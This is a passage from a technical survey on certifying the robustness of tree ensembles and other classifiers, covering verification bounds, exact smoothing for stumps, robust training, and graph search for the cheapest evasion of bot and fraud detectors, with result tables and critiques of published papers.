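Chen and colleagues compute a bound faster by using the fact that each leaf covers a box of inputs. Two leaves from different trees are compatible if their boxes overlap within the perturbation set. If every pair in a set of boxes overlaps, some point lies in all of them, which is not always true of circles. A verifier can therefore check leaves two at a time. If it picks one leaf per tree and every pair is compatible, some input in the perturbation set reaches all of them.

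Listing all these choices still takes too long for a large ensemble. Chen and colleagues divide the trees into small groups, usually of two to four, and list the compatible combinations within each group. They add up the worst total from each group instead of the worst leaf value from each tree. In the payment example, putting both trees in one group gives the exact minimum of 1. The verifier can keep merging groups to tighten the bound and stop at any time, because every intermediate bound is sound.

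The tests used ordinary boosted trees, with every feature scaled from 0 to 1. The table gives average L-infinity radii and average time per input. The linear relaxation is the integer program with fractional values allowed.

| Dataset | Exact radius | Grouped leaves | Linear relaxation | Time, exact | Time, grouped leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 0.210 | 0.208 | 0.064 | 0.012 s | 0.001 s |
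| Diabetes | 0.049 | 0.042 | 0.015 | 0.061 s | 0.018 s |
| Webspam | 0.00076 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 47 s | 0.4 s |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.0028 | 0.0022 | 0.00035 | 68 min | 1.3 s |

The grouped bound recovers between two thirds and nearly all of the exact radius. The linear relaxation is much looser and hardly faster than the exact program. For HIGGS, comparisons with the grouped bound are rough because its figure comes from 500 inputs, while the exact and linear figures come from 50.

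Chen and colleagues also ran an attack that needs no gradient. On Webspam, the changes it found had an average size of 0.027, about 35 times the true minimum. The attack alone would therefore have greatly overestimated this model's robustness.

*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) points out that each merge in the grouping method is exponentially harder than the last, so the method stalls after a few steps, and that it gives a full solution only once all the trees are in one group.

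### Trees with a single split

A decision tree with a single split is called a stump. An ensemble of stumps is much easier to certify because its score is a sum of separate contributions, one from each feature. Under L-infinity, the adversary can change each feature independently within its allowed range. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, therefore find each feature's lowest contribution by checking the thresholds within that range, then add these minima to get the exact worst-case score. For $T$ stumps, the time grows as $T \log T$, mostly because of sorting the thresholds.

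Under L1 or L2, the features share one budget. Crossing a threshold uses some of it and lowers the score by some amount, so the adversary has to choose which thresholds to cross. This is a knapsack problem, like the earlier example with four changes. *On $\ell_p$-norm Robustness of Ensemble Stumps and Trees* (2020) proves that exact verification of stumps is NP-complete for every Lp norm with $p$ between 0 and infinity, and gives a faster sound bound. Verification is easy again under L0, because the worst attack changes the features that can lower the score most.

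### Exact smoothing

Randomized smoothing normally estimates the vote from thousands of noisy copies of the input. In *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022) calculate it exactly. The noise changes each feature independently, so the contributions of different features are independent too. The normal distribution gives the probability that a noisy feature lands on each side of a threshold.

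Suppose three features each have one stump that votes for or against "fraud", and under noise they vote for it with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The first two together give no votes with probability 0.02, one with probability 0.26 and two with probability 0.72. Adding the third feature, the probability of a majority for "fraud" is

$$0.72 + 0.26 \times 0.7 = 0.902.$$

At $\sigma = 0.5$, the Gaussian formula turns this into an L2 radius of 0.65. Horváth and colleagues add one feature at a time in the same way. They round each leaf's score to a grid, typically of 100 values, because otherwise the number of possible totals would grow exponentially. Certifying about 2,000 digits with more than 500 stumps took 1.2 seconds.

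The exact calculation removes the small chance of a false certificate and the limit that sampling puts on the radius. On a task with handwritten 1s and 5s, it gave an average certified radius 33% larger than sampling with 100,000 noisy copies. The method does not work for arbitrary ensembles of deeper trees, where the same feature can interact with other features in several trees.

On Breast Cancer, Horváth and colleagues certified 83.9% of the test records at an L1 radius of 1 and 82.5% at an L2 radius of 0.7, compared with 64.2% and 60.6% for the earlier bound for stumps. On Diabetes, at an L1 radius of 0.05, certified accuracy rose from 68.2% to 72.1%, a gain of only six of the 154 test records. Each method includes its own training procedure, so the gains do not come from the proof alone.

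Categorical features need no noise. For each one, the verifier finds the largest drop in score that changing its category can cause. If the adversary may change k of these features, the verifier adds up the k largest drops and shifts the calculated distribution by their sum. The table shows balanced certified accuracy, the average of the certified accuracies for the two classes, on Adult (census records) and Credit.

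| Dataset | Changed categories | L2 radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0 | 77.5% | 73.9% | 63.3% | 35.2% |
| | 1 | 66.0% | 61.7% | 47.4% | 21.8% |
| | 2 | 51.4% | 46.2% | 29.3% | 13.4% |
| Credit | 0 | 74.1% | 70.3% | 59.7% | 53.4% |
| | 1 | 52.7% | 47.7% | 38.3% | 34.7% |
| | 2 | 29.3% | 26.0% | 19.2% | 13.0% |

A classifier that gives every input the same answer would score 50% everywhere in this table. On Credit, changing a single categorical feature lowers the smoothed classifier's score to about 50%, even when the numerical features stay the same.

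### Choosing splits by their worst case

Ordinary training builds a tree from the top down. At each step it tries many features and thresholds and keeps the split that best separates the classes, even if many training points lie close to the threshold. In *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) illustrate the problem with ten points. One split classifies eight of them correctly, but small changes can push all ten to the wrong side, while another classifies only seven correctly but still does so under any allowed change.

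One training method for robust trees scores each split by its worst case. An adversary can put any point within $\varepsilon$ of the threshold on either side. With 30 such points there are about a billion possibilities, so for boosted trees the method tries only four: no point moves, all go left, all go right, or all switch sides. The true worst case may be worse than these four, so the trained model still needs a verifier. On Diabetes, the average size of the smallest change that causes an error rose from 0.047 to 0.114, with no loss of accuracy. On the RNA dataset cod-rna, it rose from 0.034 to 0.054, but accuracy fell from 96.5% to 88.0%.

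Andriushchenko and Hein instead train boosted trees on a true bound, which adds up the worst leaf value that a perturbation can reach in each tree. The table compares their trees with normally trained ones. An integer program computes the exact robust accuracy.

| Dataset and L-infinity radius | Training | Standard accuracy | Exact robust accuracy | Certified by worst leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
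| Breast Cancer, 0.3 | Normal | 99.3% | 19.0% | 18.2% |
| | Robust | 99.3% | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| Diabetes, 0.05 | Normal | 77.3% | 44.8% | 38.3% |
| | Robust | 72.7% | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| cod-rna, 0.025 | Normal | 96.6% | 62.4% | 52.9% |
| | Robust | 93.1% | 78.7% | 78.6% |

After robust training, the simplest bound is almost exact, so a defender can skip both the integer program and the grouping of leaves. Models for handwritten digits suggest a reason. Most pixels are 0 or 1, and robust training with $\varepsilon = 0.3$ put nearly all thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7, so changing such a pixel by 0.3 rarely moves it across a threshold. The adversary can then change which leaf the input reaches in only a few trees, so the bound rarely combines leaves that no single input can reach together.

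Training on attacked examples works less well for boosting. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because new examples affect only the trees added later, and the fragile early trees stay in the model. When Kantchelian and colleagues trained on examples with up to 28 changed pixels, their model became harder to evade under L0 but easier to evade under L1, L2 and L-infinity.

Later methods refine the choice of splits. *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2020) chooses splits faster and allows different limits for raising and lowering a feature. *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021) optimises a whole tree of limited depth at once. *Treant* (2019) trains against attackers who find some features harder to change than others.

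### Tree verification in 2025 and 2026

Exact verification is now practical for many moderately sized ensembles, but it still scales poorly. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports verification times from 0.1 to 1,000 seconds, which depended mostly on the dataset and grew exponentially with model size. Verifying random forests took about ten times as long as verifying boosted trees.

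Some recent work on the same models addresses different questions. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) computes the smallest number of feature changes that flips a random forest's decision, and lists every way to flip it with that many changes. Other researchers verify sensitivity, meaning whether changes to chosen features can alter the decision for at least one possible input, rather than for one given input. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) cites one such method that handles ensembles of 800 trees.

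The strongest recent result for a security task comes from *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), which uses integer programs to certify network intrusion detectors. At radius 0.5, the random forest provably still detects between 98.8% and 99.3% of the attack traffic, and XGBoost between 99.3% and 99.7%. The paper describes this robustness as unexpected, since other tree ensembles have been easy to evade. Under a query-based attack, the random forest still detected 99.8%, so the attack probably missed some evasions that the exact search found. The attack tries only the two ends of each feature's range, so it can miss a leaf in the middle.

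*Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* argues that certified methods often scale poorly to large tables with many constraints, which limits their use in finance. The integer program can include such constraints but may run too long. The grouped bound is fast and accepts any box, meaning a separate range for each feature, so it can handle fixed features and one-way changes. But a box cannot express that exactly one card type must apply, or that a loan's instalment follows from its term, so the bound also covers impossible records.

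## Finding the cheapest evasion by graph search

A defender can avoid impossible records by searching only among feasible ones. Kulynych and colleagues do this with a graph, and when their search succeeds, the evasion it returns is provably the cheapest in the graph. They criticise norm-based certificates as a poor fit for bot and malware detectors, but also use such certificates to speed up the search.

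### The transformation graph

A transformation graph has a node for every feasible example and an edge for every change that the adversary can make in one step. Each edge has a direction and a cost. If an adversary can buy replies but not remove them, an edge leads from 10 replies to 11, but none leads back. The cost of a path is the sum of the costs of its edges. Writing $C(x, x')$ for the cost of the cheapest path from $x$ to $x'$, the minimal adversarial cost is

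$$c^* = \min_{x'} \, C(x, x') \quad \text{over all } x' \text{ that meet the adversary's goal.}$$

A single edge can change several features at once, such as a loan's term and its instalment, and the edge's cost can depend on the node where it starts. Norms cannot express either property. The graph doesn't depend on the classifier, so a defender can use the same graph to test several detectors. The program never has to store the whole graph, because it can generate a node's neighbours when the search reaches that node.

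The size of the graph is still a problem, but the example Kulynych and colleagues use to illustrate it has a small graph. Their toy detector uses only an account's age in days and its number of replies. Each step raises or lowers one of these by 1, and neither can move by more than 30. Each feature therefore has only 61 possible final values, so the graph has at most $61^2 = 3{,}721$ nodes, and visiting them all at a billionth of a second each would take about four microseconds. Kulynych and colleagues instead bound the number of nodes by $4^{30}$, or about $10^{18}$, and calculate that the search would take 36 years at the same speed. Their bound is far too high because $4^{30}$ counts sequences of 30 steps, and huge numbers of these lead to the same account.

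The number of possible accounts grows exponentially with the number of features. Ten features with 20 possible values each give $20^{10}$, or about $10^{13}$, accounts. Visiting them all at the same speed would take nearly three hours, and with fifteen features it would take a thousand years.

### Searching in order of cost

Uniform-cost search keeps a queue of nodes, each with the cost of the lowest-cost path found to it so far. It repeatedly removes the node with the lowest cost. If this node meets the adversary's goal, the search ends. Otherwise, the search expands the node by adding its neighbours to the queue.

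The first goal node removed from the queue is a cheapest evasion. Any other route to a goal must still pass through a node in the queue. Reaching that node already costs at least as much, and the remaining edges can only add to the cost.

In the earlier four-change example, A costs $20, B $15, C $40 and D $5. Uniform-cost search starts with no changes and then tries D, B, A, B with D, A with D, and A with B, none of which costs more than $35. It then tries A, B and D together, which evades the detector for $40.

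Uniform-cost search doesn't use the classifier's score, so it spends as much time on low-cost combinations that make no progress toward evasion as on promising ones. A* adds a heuristic $h(v)$, which estimates the remaining cost from node $v$ to the nearest goal. If $g(v)$ is the cost of reaching $v$, A* always selects the node with the lowest $g(v) + h(v)$ next.

### Why a certificate can guide the search

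A* finds a cheapest evasion if its heuristic is admissible, meaning that $h(v)$ never exceeds the true remaining cost. Kulynych and colleagues prove that a certificate over a continuous space gives an admissible heuristic when each edge's cost is the size of the change it makes, measured in some norm.

Let $r(v)$ be the distance from $v$ to the nearest point that meets the adversary's goal, including points that no real account could produce. By the triangle inequality, any path from $v$ to a goal node $t$ has a cost of at least $\|v - t\| \ge r(v)$. So $r(v)$ is an admissible heuristic, as is any certified radius, since it never exceeds $r(v)$. Both are zero at a goal node. For a linear classifier, the dual-norm formula gives $r(v)$ directly.

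When $h$ is admissible, A* finds a minimum-cost evasion. At any moment before the search ends, the queue contains some node $v$ on a minimum-cost path, with $g(v)$ measured along that path. Admissibility gives $g(v) + h(v) \le c^*$. A goal node reached at a cost above $c^*$ has a higher total, so A* removes $v$ first.

The same argument shows that the lowest total in the queue never exceeds $c^*$, so a defender who stops the search early still has a lower bound on the minimal adversarial cost.

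(In their table of algorithms, Kulynych and colleagues give the total as the cost of the last edge plus the heuristic. The proof needs the cost of the whole path, as in the standard version of A*, so this is probably a slip in notation.)

A* can also trade some accuracy for speed by multiplying the heuristic by a factor $\varepsilon > 1$, which favours nodes that seem close to a goal. For the node $v$ on a cheapest path,

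$$g(v) + \varepsilon h(v) \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\big(g(v) + h(v)\big) \;\le\; \varepsilon c^*.$$

A goal node's total equals its cost, so the search cannot remove a goal node that costs more than $\varepsilon c^*$ before it removes $v$. The evasion it returns therefore costs at most $\varepsilon$ times the minimum cost $c^*$, so dividing the returned cost by $\varepsilon$ gives a lower bound on $c^*$.

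### Three lower bounds for the four changes

The heuristic depends on how much freedom the continuous adversary has. In the four-change example, the lower bound was $19.38 with unlimited repeats and $36 with fractions of each change up to one whole change, while the exact minimum is $40. Both relaxations include every feasible example, so both give admissible heuristics. A* can repeat either calculation at later nodes, using what remains of the score. With the tighter bound, it removes these nodes from the queue:

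| Changes bought | Spent | Least cost of the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $36 | $36 |
| D | $5 | $31 | $36 |
| B | $15 | $21 | $36 |
| B, D | $20 | $16 | $36 |
| A | $20 | $18 | $38 |
| A, D | $25 | $13 | $38 |
| A, B | $35 | $3.75 | $38.75 |
| A, B, D | $40 | $0 | $40 |

The total rises from $36 to the exact answer, but A* expands the same seven nodes as uniform-cost search. All seven are part of the cheapest evasion, so no admissible heuristic can rule any of them out.

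The order of purchases makes no difference, so the defender can remove the duplicate routes by making the adversary buy in the order D, B, A, C. An adversary who starts with B can no longer buy D and must spend at least $47 in total. A* now expands only three nodes (no changes, D, and B with D) before it finds the $40 evasion, while uniform-cost search still expands seven.

On the original graph, a weight of $\varepsilon = 3$ also reduces expansions to three, but the search returns B and C at a cost of $55. Dividing by 3 gives a lower bound of $18.33, which is worse than the $36 bound available before the search began. A defender should keep the higher of the two bounds.

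### Evading the Twitter-bot detector

Kulynych and colleagues tested the method on Twitter accounts from April 2016 that people had labelled as bots or humans. They used 1,289 accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers, 1,160 for training and 129 for testing. Their detector was a logistic regression, a linear classifier that converts its score into a probability. It classified 88% of the test accounts correctly, compared with 65% for always guessing the more common class. The attack started from the 41 test accounts that the detector classified as bots.

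Each of the eleven numerical features was divided into up to 20 buckets holding similar numbers of accounts. One change moves a feature to the next bucket up or down, or adds or removes one of six kinds of app used for posting. The whole graph can have about $10^{16}$ nodes.

On average, the cheapest evasion took 2.2 changes to flip the decision and 3.9 to raise the detector's confidence that the account was human to at least 75%. For one bot, dropping one kind of app and raising the number of favourites by one bucket increased the detector's estimated probability that the account was human from 12% to 54%.

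These numbers are small, but the changes they count can take very different amounts of effort. Moving an account's age from the bucket of 1,177 to 1,270 days to the next one can mean waiting three months, yet it counts the same as dropping an app. The search also allows the adversary to make an account younger, which in practice requires switching to another account. The proof still holds, because allowing this change can only lower the minimum.

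A missing edge is more serious. The detector also uses the total number of apps, which the graph treats as independent of the list of app kinds. In some of the published evasions, an account goes from one kind of app to two while the total stays the same. In reality, adding an app would probably change both features in one step. If both changes help the adversary, the true minimum could be lower than the one the search found.

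### How loose the continuous bound was

The buckets are one-hot encoded, so a single change has a different size in each norm, as with the payment-card types. Kulynych and colleagues give the average distance to the decision boundary in each of three norms. Dividing each distance by the size of one change in that norm makes them comparable.

| Norm | Cost of one change | Average continuous distance | Distance in changes |
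|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| L2 | 1.41 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| L-infinity | 1 | 0.059 | 0.06 |

The true average was 2.2 changes, so the L1 bound is typically too low by a factor of about two, and the L-infinity bound is nearly useless. In L1, the continuous adversary puts its whole budget into the entry with the largest weight, whereas a real adversary has to change two entries together and pass through the buckets in order.

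For individual accounts, the minimal cost was up to 26 times the L1 distance. A ratio this large can arise when an account's score is barely above zero. If the account lies 0.077 from the boundary, one real change still costs 2, which is 26 times as much. Rounding the bound up to a whole number of changes would remove most of this gap with no downside.

The reported maximum of 486 times for the 75% goal is hard to explain. To reach that goal, a flagged account has to bring its score from above 0 down to −1.10, so its continuous distance can't be tiny. The published averages and examples suggest it is at least about 0.4. A ratio of 486 would then require roughly 100 changes, but the average was 3.9. The two sides of this comparison probably use different goals or different accounts.

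### Speed

With the L1 heuristic, A* expanded up to 32 times fewer nodes than uniform-cost search when the goal was to flip the decision, and between 2 and 31 times fewer for the 75% goal. A* did not always run faster, which Kulynych and colleagues attribute to their Python code. The L2 and L-infinity heuristics took as long as uniform-cost search because their values were too small compared with the cost of a step to affect the search order much.

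Weighting the heuristic helped far more, cutting the running time by three orders of magnitude at $\varepsilon = 5$. At every tested weight, up to 10, the evasions that flipped the decision still had the minimum cost, and those for the 75% goal cost at most 1.2 times the minimum. Hill climbing, which keeps only the most promising node and never backtracks, found equally cheap evasions in less time. But their costs are only upper bounds on the minimum, because hill climbing doesn't rule out cheaper evasions along the paths it abandons.

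The linear detector doesn't need a graph search. Its features contribute separately to the score, and each change counts as one step. A program can record the largest score reduction that each feature offers for one step, two steps and so on, and then combine the features one at a time, keeping the largest total reduction for each number of steps. This takes a few thousand operations and gives the exact minimum number of steps needed to evade the detector. The experiment is therefore a good check that A* works, but weak evidence that it can handle problems without such a shortcut.

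### The price in dollars

In a second graph, Kulynych and colleagues let the adversary raise only the four features that online services sell. Each step cost the 2018 price, given earlier, of the smallest increase that reaches the next bucket. They ran uniform-cost search because they had not derived a heuristic for these prices.

| Goal | Accounts that can evade | Lowest cost | Average cost | Highest cost |
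|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the decision | 70% | $0.02 | $35.70 | $281.60 |
| At least 75% confidence in "not bot" | 19% | $3.80 | $57.60 | $218.20 |

The averages cover only the accounts that can evade, about 29 in the first row and 8 in the second. The highest cost is lower for the harder goal because the account that needed $281.60 to flip the decision presumably cannot reach 75% confidence, so it is left out of the second row.

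The lowest cost, $0.02, is less than the $0.025 price of a single like because the calculation multiplies this price by the increase in the average number of likes per tweet, not by the number of likes the adversary has to buy. Raising the average by 0.8 on an account with 50 tweets takes 40 likes and costs $1. The reported cost is lower than the actual cost in such cases, so it is still a valid lower bound.

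The graph also leaves out a side effect of buying tweets, which can make the reported cost too high. Each purchased tweet lowers the account's average likes and retweets per tweet, since the new tweet has none yet. If lower averages make the account look more human, the adversary gets this benefit for free. The missing option to delete tweets, noted earlier, can also make the reported cost too high.

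### What a failed search proves

For the other 30% of the accounts, about 12, the search found no evasion. With four features and 20 buckets each, the graph has at most 160,000 nodes, so uniform-cost search can visit every node the adversary can reach. If none of them meets the goal, no budget is large enough. This guarantee is stronger than any minimum cost in dollars, but it holds only for an adversary limited to buying changes to these four features, not for a bot's owner who switches to another app or waits for the account to age.

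A search that runs out of time cannot support this conclusion, so *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three answers. The method returns "yes" if it finds an allowed action that changes the decision, returns "no" if it proves that none exists, and otherwise abstains. It lists every feature vector a person can reach, then runs the classifier on each one. The list doesn't depend on the classifier, so the method works equally well for neural networks and tree ensembles.

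The list grows exponentially with the number of features. To keep it manageable, Kothari and colleagues divide the features into groups so that no rule links features in different groups, list the possible values of each group separately, and then combine the lists. The combined list can still be very long, and the method works only for discrete features.

They mainly study the opposite of evasion: loan applicants whom a model rejects whatever they change. On a set of credit records from the scoring company FICO, they proved this for 22.2% of the applicants rejected by a logistic regression and 31.3% of those rejected by a random forest. DiCE, a tool that suggests changes to rejected applicants, returned nothing for 42.7% of those rejected by boosted trees, but about half of these applicants had an option that DiCE missed. A detector's owner would likewise be wrong to treat a failed search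 for an evasion as a certificate that none exists.

### Non-linear classifiers

The distance to the decision boundary is much harder to compute for a non-linear classifier. For a support vector machine with a curved boundary, Kulynych and colleagues estimated it with the gradient shortcut described earlier. This estimate can exceed the true distance, so A* is no longer guaranteed to find a cheapest evasion. Every evasion it found in their test was still a cheapest one, but they knew this only because they had also run uniform-cost search. Computing the gradients took so long that A* saved no time unless they weighted the heuristic by more than 2.

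A sound alternative is to compute a certified radius at every node with a neural network verifier. At one second per node, a search that visits a million nodes would take more than 11 days. A Lipschitz network gives a radius in a single run, but usually in L2, which worked poorly in the Twitter experiment. For tree ensembles, the integer program of Kantchelian and colleagues finds the smallest evasion without a graph, at least for cost functions that can be encoded in the program.

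*Discrete Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* reports that finding the best discrete attack is NP-hard even for convex classifiers. But if the attack is submodular, meaning that each change has less effect the more changes the adversary has already made, greedy search achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the largest effect possible with the same number of changes. The defender can use this as a certificate, because if a greedy attack lowers the score by 1, no attack with the same number of changes can lower it by more than about 1.58. *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack* notes that strict submodularity limits which classifiers a developer can use.

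Without such a guarantee, a greedy attack can find an evasion that costs far more than the minimum. In their paper on cost and utility, Kireev and colleagues ran a greedy graph search against logistic regression, boosted trees and a neural network for tabular data, and compared its results with those of uniform-cost search. The median greedy evasion had the minimum cost, and the average cost was 1.8 times the minimum, but for some examples the greedy evasion cost more than 100 times the minimum. Using the greedy result as the cost of evasion would greatly overstate the security of those examples.

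The minimal cost also applies only to the classifier that the search examined. When Kulynych and colleagues tested the evasions found for the logistic regression on four non-linear detectors, between 38% and 74% of the evasions that only flipped the decision also worked, as did between 84% and 100% of those found for the 75% goal. An adversary can therefore often succeed by finding evasions for a substitute model, but a defender who replaces the detector has to compute the minimal costs again.

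In the paper's other experiment, an observer of encrypted traffic uses a support vector machine to guess which website someone is visiting, and the user adds dummy packets to mislead it. No admissible heuristic was available, so Kulynych and colleagues used hill climbing guided by the classifier's confidence. It succeeded on all 577 traffic records, adding 12 packets on average and never more than 52, while existing defences added up to 3,000. The comparison favours the search because it uses the complete record before adding any packets, which a defence in live traffic cannot do. The average of 12 is only an upper bound on the minimum average needed.

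A simpler defence for the bot detector is to ignore the features that an adversary can pay to change. Kireev and colleagues trained classifiers on a larger Twitter dataset and set every feature that their adversary could change to zero. The adversary could then no longer influence the decision by buying anything, and average accuracy fell only from 77.5% to 77.3%. On the IEEE-CIS payments, the same step lowered accuracy much more, from 75.5% to 68.5%.

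## Proving and training for a money budget

A graph search finds the cheapest evasion in dollars, but only if the graph is small enough. For larger problems, the defender can convert a certificate on the number of changes into a dollar amount, or use prices to define the perturbation set. Many published defences are instead classifiers trained against an adversary with a budget and then tested with attacks, which give only an upper bound on the cost of evasion.

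### From a number of changes to a sum of money

If an L0 certificate covers any $r$ changed features, every evasion has to change at least $r + 1$. Let $q_{(1)} \le q_{(2)} \le \dots$ be the prices of the features, lowest first, where a feature's price is that of the cheapest possible change to it. Every evasion then costs at least

$$q_{(1)} + q_{(2)} + \dots + q_{(r+1)}.$$

In the four-change example, where A costs $20, B $15, C $40 and D $5, no single change evades the detector. An evasion therefore needs at least two changes, and the two cheapest, B and D, cost $20 together. This converted bound is half the true minimum of $40. B and D together don't evade the detector, and the only pair that does, B and C, costs $55.

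The same loss appears when the defender starts from a budget. An adversary with $30 can afford two changes but not three, since the three cheapest cost $40. The defender would therefore need a certificate for any two changes, and none exists because changing both B and C evades the detector. The count certificate can't cover a $30 budget, even though the detector is safe against it.

Checking each affordable combination avoids the problem. With $30, the adversary can buy A, B or D alone, or D with either A or B. The most effective of these lowers the detector's score of 3.1 by 2.3, so none succeeds.

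A third method gives each feature a range that covers every change the whole budget could buy for that feature alone. The resulting box is easy to certify for tree ensembles, but it lets the adversary spend the full budget on every feature at once. With a $30 budget, the box contains A, B and D together, which evade the detector. The table compares these methods with the two relaxations from earlier sections.

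| What the proof lets the adversary do | Proves safety below |
|---|---|
| Repeat any change without limit | $19.38 |
| Make any one change, whatever its price | $20 |
| Make every individually affordable change at once | $20 |
| Buy fractions of each change | $36 |
| Buy only affordable combinations | $40 |

When a certificate for a number of changed features is converted into a money guarantee, the result depends heavily on the cheapest features. In their paper on cost and utility, Kireev and colleagues price changes to the IEEE-CIS online payments at $0.10 for a different device type, $0.20 for a different email domain and $20 for a different type of payment card. A certificate for one changed feature guarantees only that a successful attack costs at least $0.30, since the adversary can change the device type and the email domain. A certificate for two raises the minimum to $20.30, because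 the adversary then has to buy the card as well.

The conversion also assumes that the adversary pays for each feature separately. If one purchase can change up to three features, a certificate for five changes shows only that an evasion needs at least six changes, and therefore at least two purchases. The defender can then guarantee only that an evasion costs at least the sum of the two lowest purchase prices.

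Randomized smoothing can use the prices directly. Suppose the noise hides feature $i$ with probability $e^{-\lambda q_i}$, where $q_i$ is its price and $\lambda$ is a constant. If the adversary spends $C$ in total, the noise hides all the changed features with probability at least $e^{-\lambda C}$, because multiplying the probabilities adds up the prices. In those cases the original and altered inputs look the same. With two classes, the argument for random deletion then certifies every budget

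$$C < \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\ln\frac{1}{1.5 - p_A}.$$

For $\lambda = 0.05$ and a 95% vote, the certified budget is about $12. On the payment data, the noise would hide the device type in 99.5% of the copies, the email domain in 99% and the card type in 37%. Features that the adversary can't change have an infinite price and always stay visible. The guarantee therefore requires the classifier to make accurate decisions almost without the features that are cheap to change.

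### Prices inside the norm

A numerical feature can change by different amounts, so its cost usually depends on the size of the change. If one unit of feature $i$ costs $q_i$, a budget $B$ gives the perturbation set

$$\sum_i q_i\,|\delta_i| \le B.$$

This is an L1 ball with rescaled axes. For a linear classifier, the best attack puts the whole budget into the feature with the largest weight per dollar. Take the earlier classifier with weights $(3, 4)$ and score 2, and suppose changing the first feature by one unit costs $10 and changing the second by one unit costs $40. The unweighted L1 attack changes the second feature by 0.5, which costs $20. The cheapest attack changes the first feature by 0.67, which costs $6.67.

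The same step works for a neural network. Linear relaxation gives a lower bound $a \cdot x' + c$ on the margin, and over the weighted L1 ball this is never less than

$$a \cdot x + c - B \max_i \frac{|a_i|}{q_i}.$$

A positive result is a certificate in money, provided the verifier computed the bounds inside the network for the same set.

Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, develop certificates for the more general set $\|\Omega\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$, where the matrix $\Omega$ rescales the features and can link them. They choose $\Omega$ from data instead of prices. Some versions allow larger changes to features that correlate strongly with the label or contribute most to the network's output, as measured by Shapley values. Another uses the covariance of the features, so changes resembling natural variation in the data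 count as small.

The linear relaxation uses $\varepsilon\|\Omega^{-1}\nu\|_q$ in place of the usual dual norm, where $\nu$ is the vector that multiplies the input in the bound. This is correct when $\Omega$ is symmetric, as it is when each feature has its own weight. For other matrices, the proof needs the transpose of the inverse.

For smoothing, they use Gaussian noise with covariance $\Sigma$. Rescaling the features turns this into ordinary Gaussian smoothing, so with two classes the decision is safe whenever

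$$\sqrt{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta} < \Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

The published theorem instead subtracts the median of a chi distribution from its $p_A$ quantile. For 31 features and 99% of the votes, this gives about 1.7 rather than 2.3, which is safe but smaller than necessary.

They tested both methods on Twitter accounts with 31 features. One network was trained on uniform changes and the other on changes shaped by the covariance of legitimate accounts. The table shows the share of spammers they certified.

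| Certified set | Relaxation, uniform training | Relaxation, covariance training | Smoothing, uniform training | Smoothing, covariance training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 34.72% | 42.95% | 50.96% | 61.8% |
| Shapley weights | 72.64% | 74.65% | 64.24% | 71.25% |
| Correlation weights | 76.8% | 78.38% | 61.11% | 67.14% |
| Covariance of legitimate accounts | 80.2% | 81.3% | 66.45% | 90.11% |

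Erdemir and colleagues conclude that non-uniform sets give better certification, but each row certifies a different claim. The first network's figure rises from 34.72% to 80.2% while the network itself is unchanged, so it didn't become more robust.

The scale of the sets is also in doubt. By the paper's definition, no Shapley or correlation weight exceeds 1, so at the same $\varepsilon$ the weighted set contains the whole uniform ball and should be harder to certify. The experiment probably used a different scale. It is fairer to compare the two networks within a row, where the covariance training helped every time, by 1 to 24 percentage points.

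Other results in the paper come only from attacks. An ordinary network detected 11.1% of malicious PDF files altered by EvadeML, an attack that adds, removes and swaps objects in the files. Training on uniform changes raised the detection rate to 87.4%, and training on covariance-shaped changes raised it to 92.9%.

Perturbation sets based on data don't guarantee robustness against an attacker with a given money budget. Among ordinary accounts, the number of followers may rise with the number of messages from friends. A spammer can break this pattern cheaply by buying followers, and the resulting change may lie far outside a set based on covariance.

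### Adversaries with a budget and adversaries who want a profit

Kireev and colleagues define two adversaries. The cost-bounded adversary has the same budget $\varepsilon$ for every input and uses any feasible evasion with $c(x, x') \le \varepsilon$. The gain-seeking adversary compares the cost with what a successful evasion earns. If the gain is $g(x)$ and the adversary wants a profit of at least $\tau$, an evasion is worthwhile when

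$$g(x) - c(x, x') \ge \tau.$$

When changing the input doesn't change the gain, this is the same as a separate budget $g(x) - \tau$ for each input.

Suppose the cheapest evasion costs $40 and the adversary only wants to avoid a loss, so $\tau = 0$. A certificate proving this minimal cost protects a $35 payment, because the adversary would lose $5, but not a $45 payment, which would leave a $5 profit. For a payment with gain $g$, the defender must prove that every evasion costs more than $g - \tau$.

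Loose bounds matter more with a money budget. In the four-change example, the count conversion guarantees safety only up to $20, so it can't prove that the $35 payment is safe, but the exact bound can.

Certified accuracy at a single fixed budget also does not show how much money is at risk. Suppose a detector flags payments of $15, $35 and $300, and each has a certified cost of $40. Two of the three payments are unprofitable to attack, but they account for only $50 of the $350 total.

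If the adversary can also raise the payment, the bound on evasion cost has to cover the larger gain. A minimum evasion cost of $40 doesn't protect a $35 payment if the fraudster can raise it to $100 at no extra cost. The certificate also doesn't deter someone who wants to cause damage and accepts a loss.

### Making the training fast enough

Training against these adversaries requires thousands of adversarial examples in every pass through the data, and the graph search of Kireev and colleagues can take seconds to find one. For training, they therefore replace the set of feasible changes with a continuous set on which projected gradient descent works.

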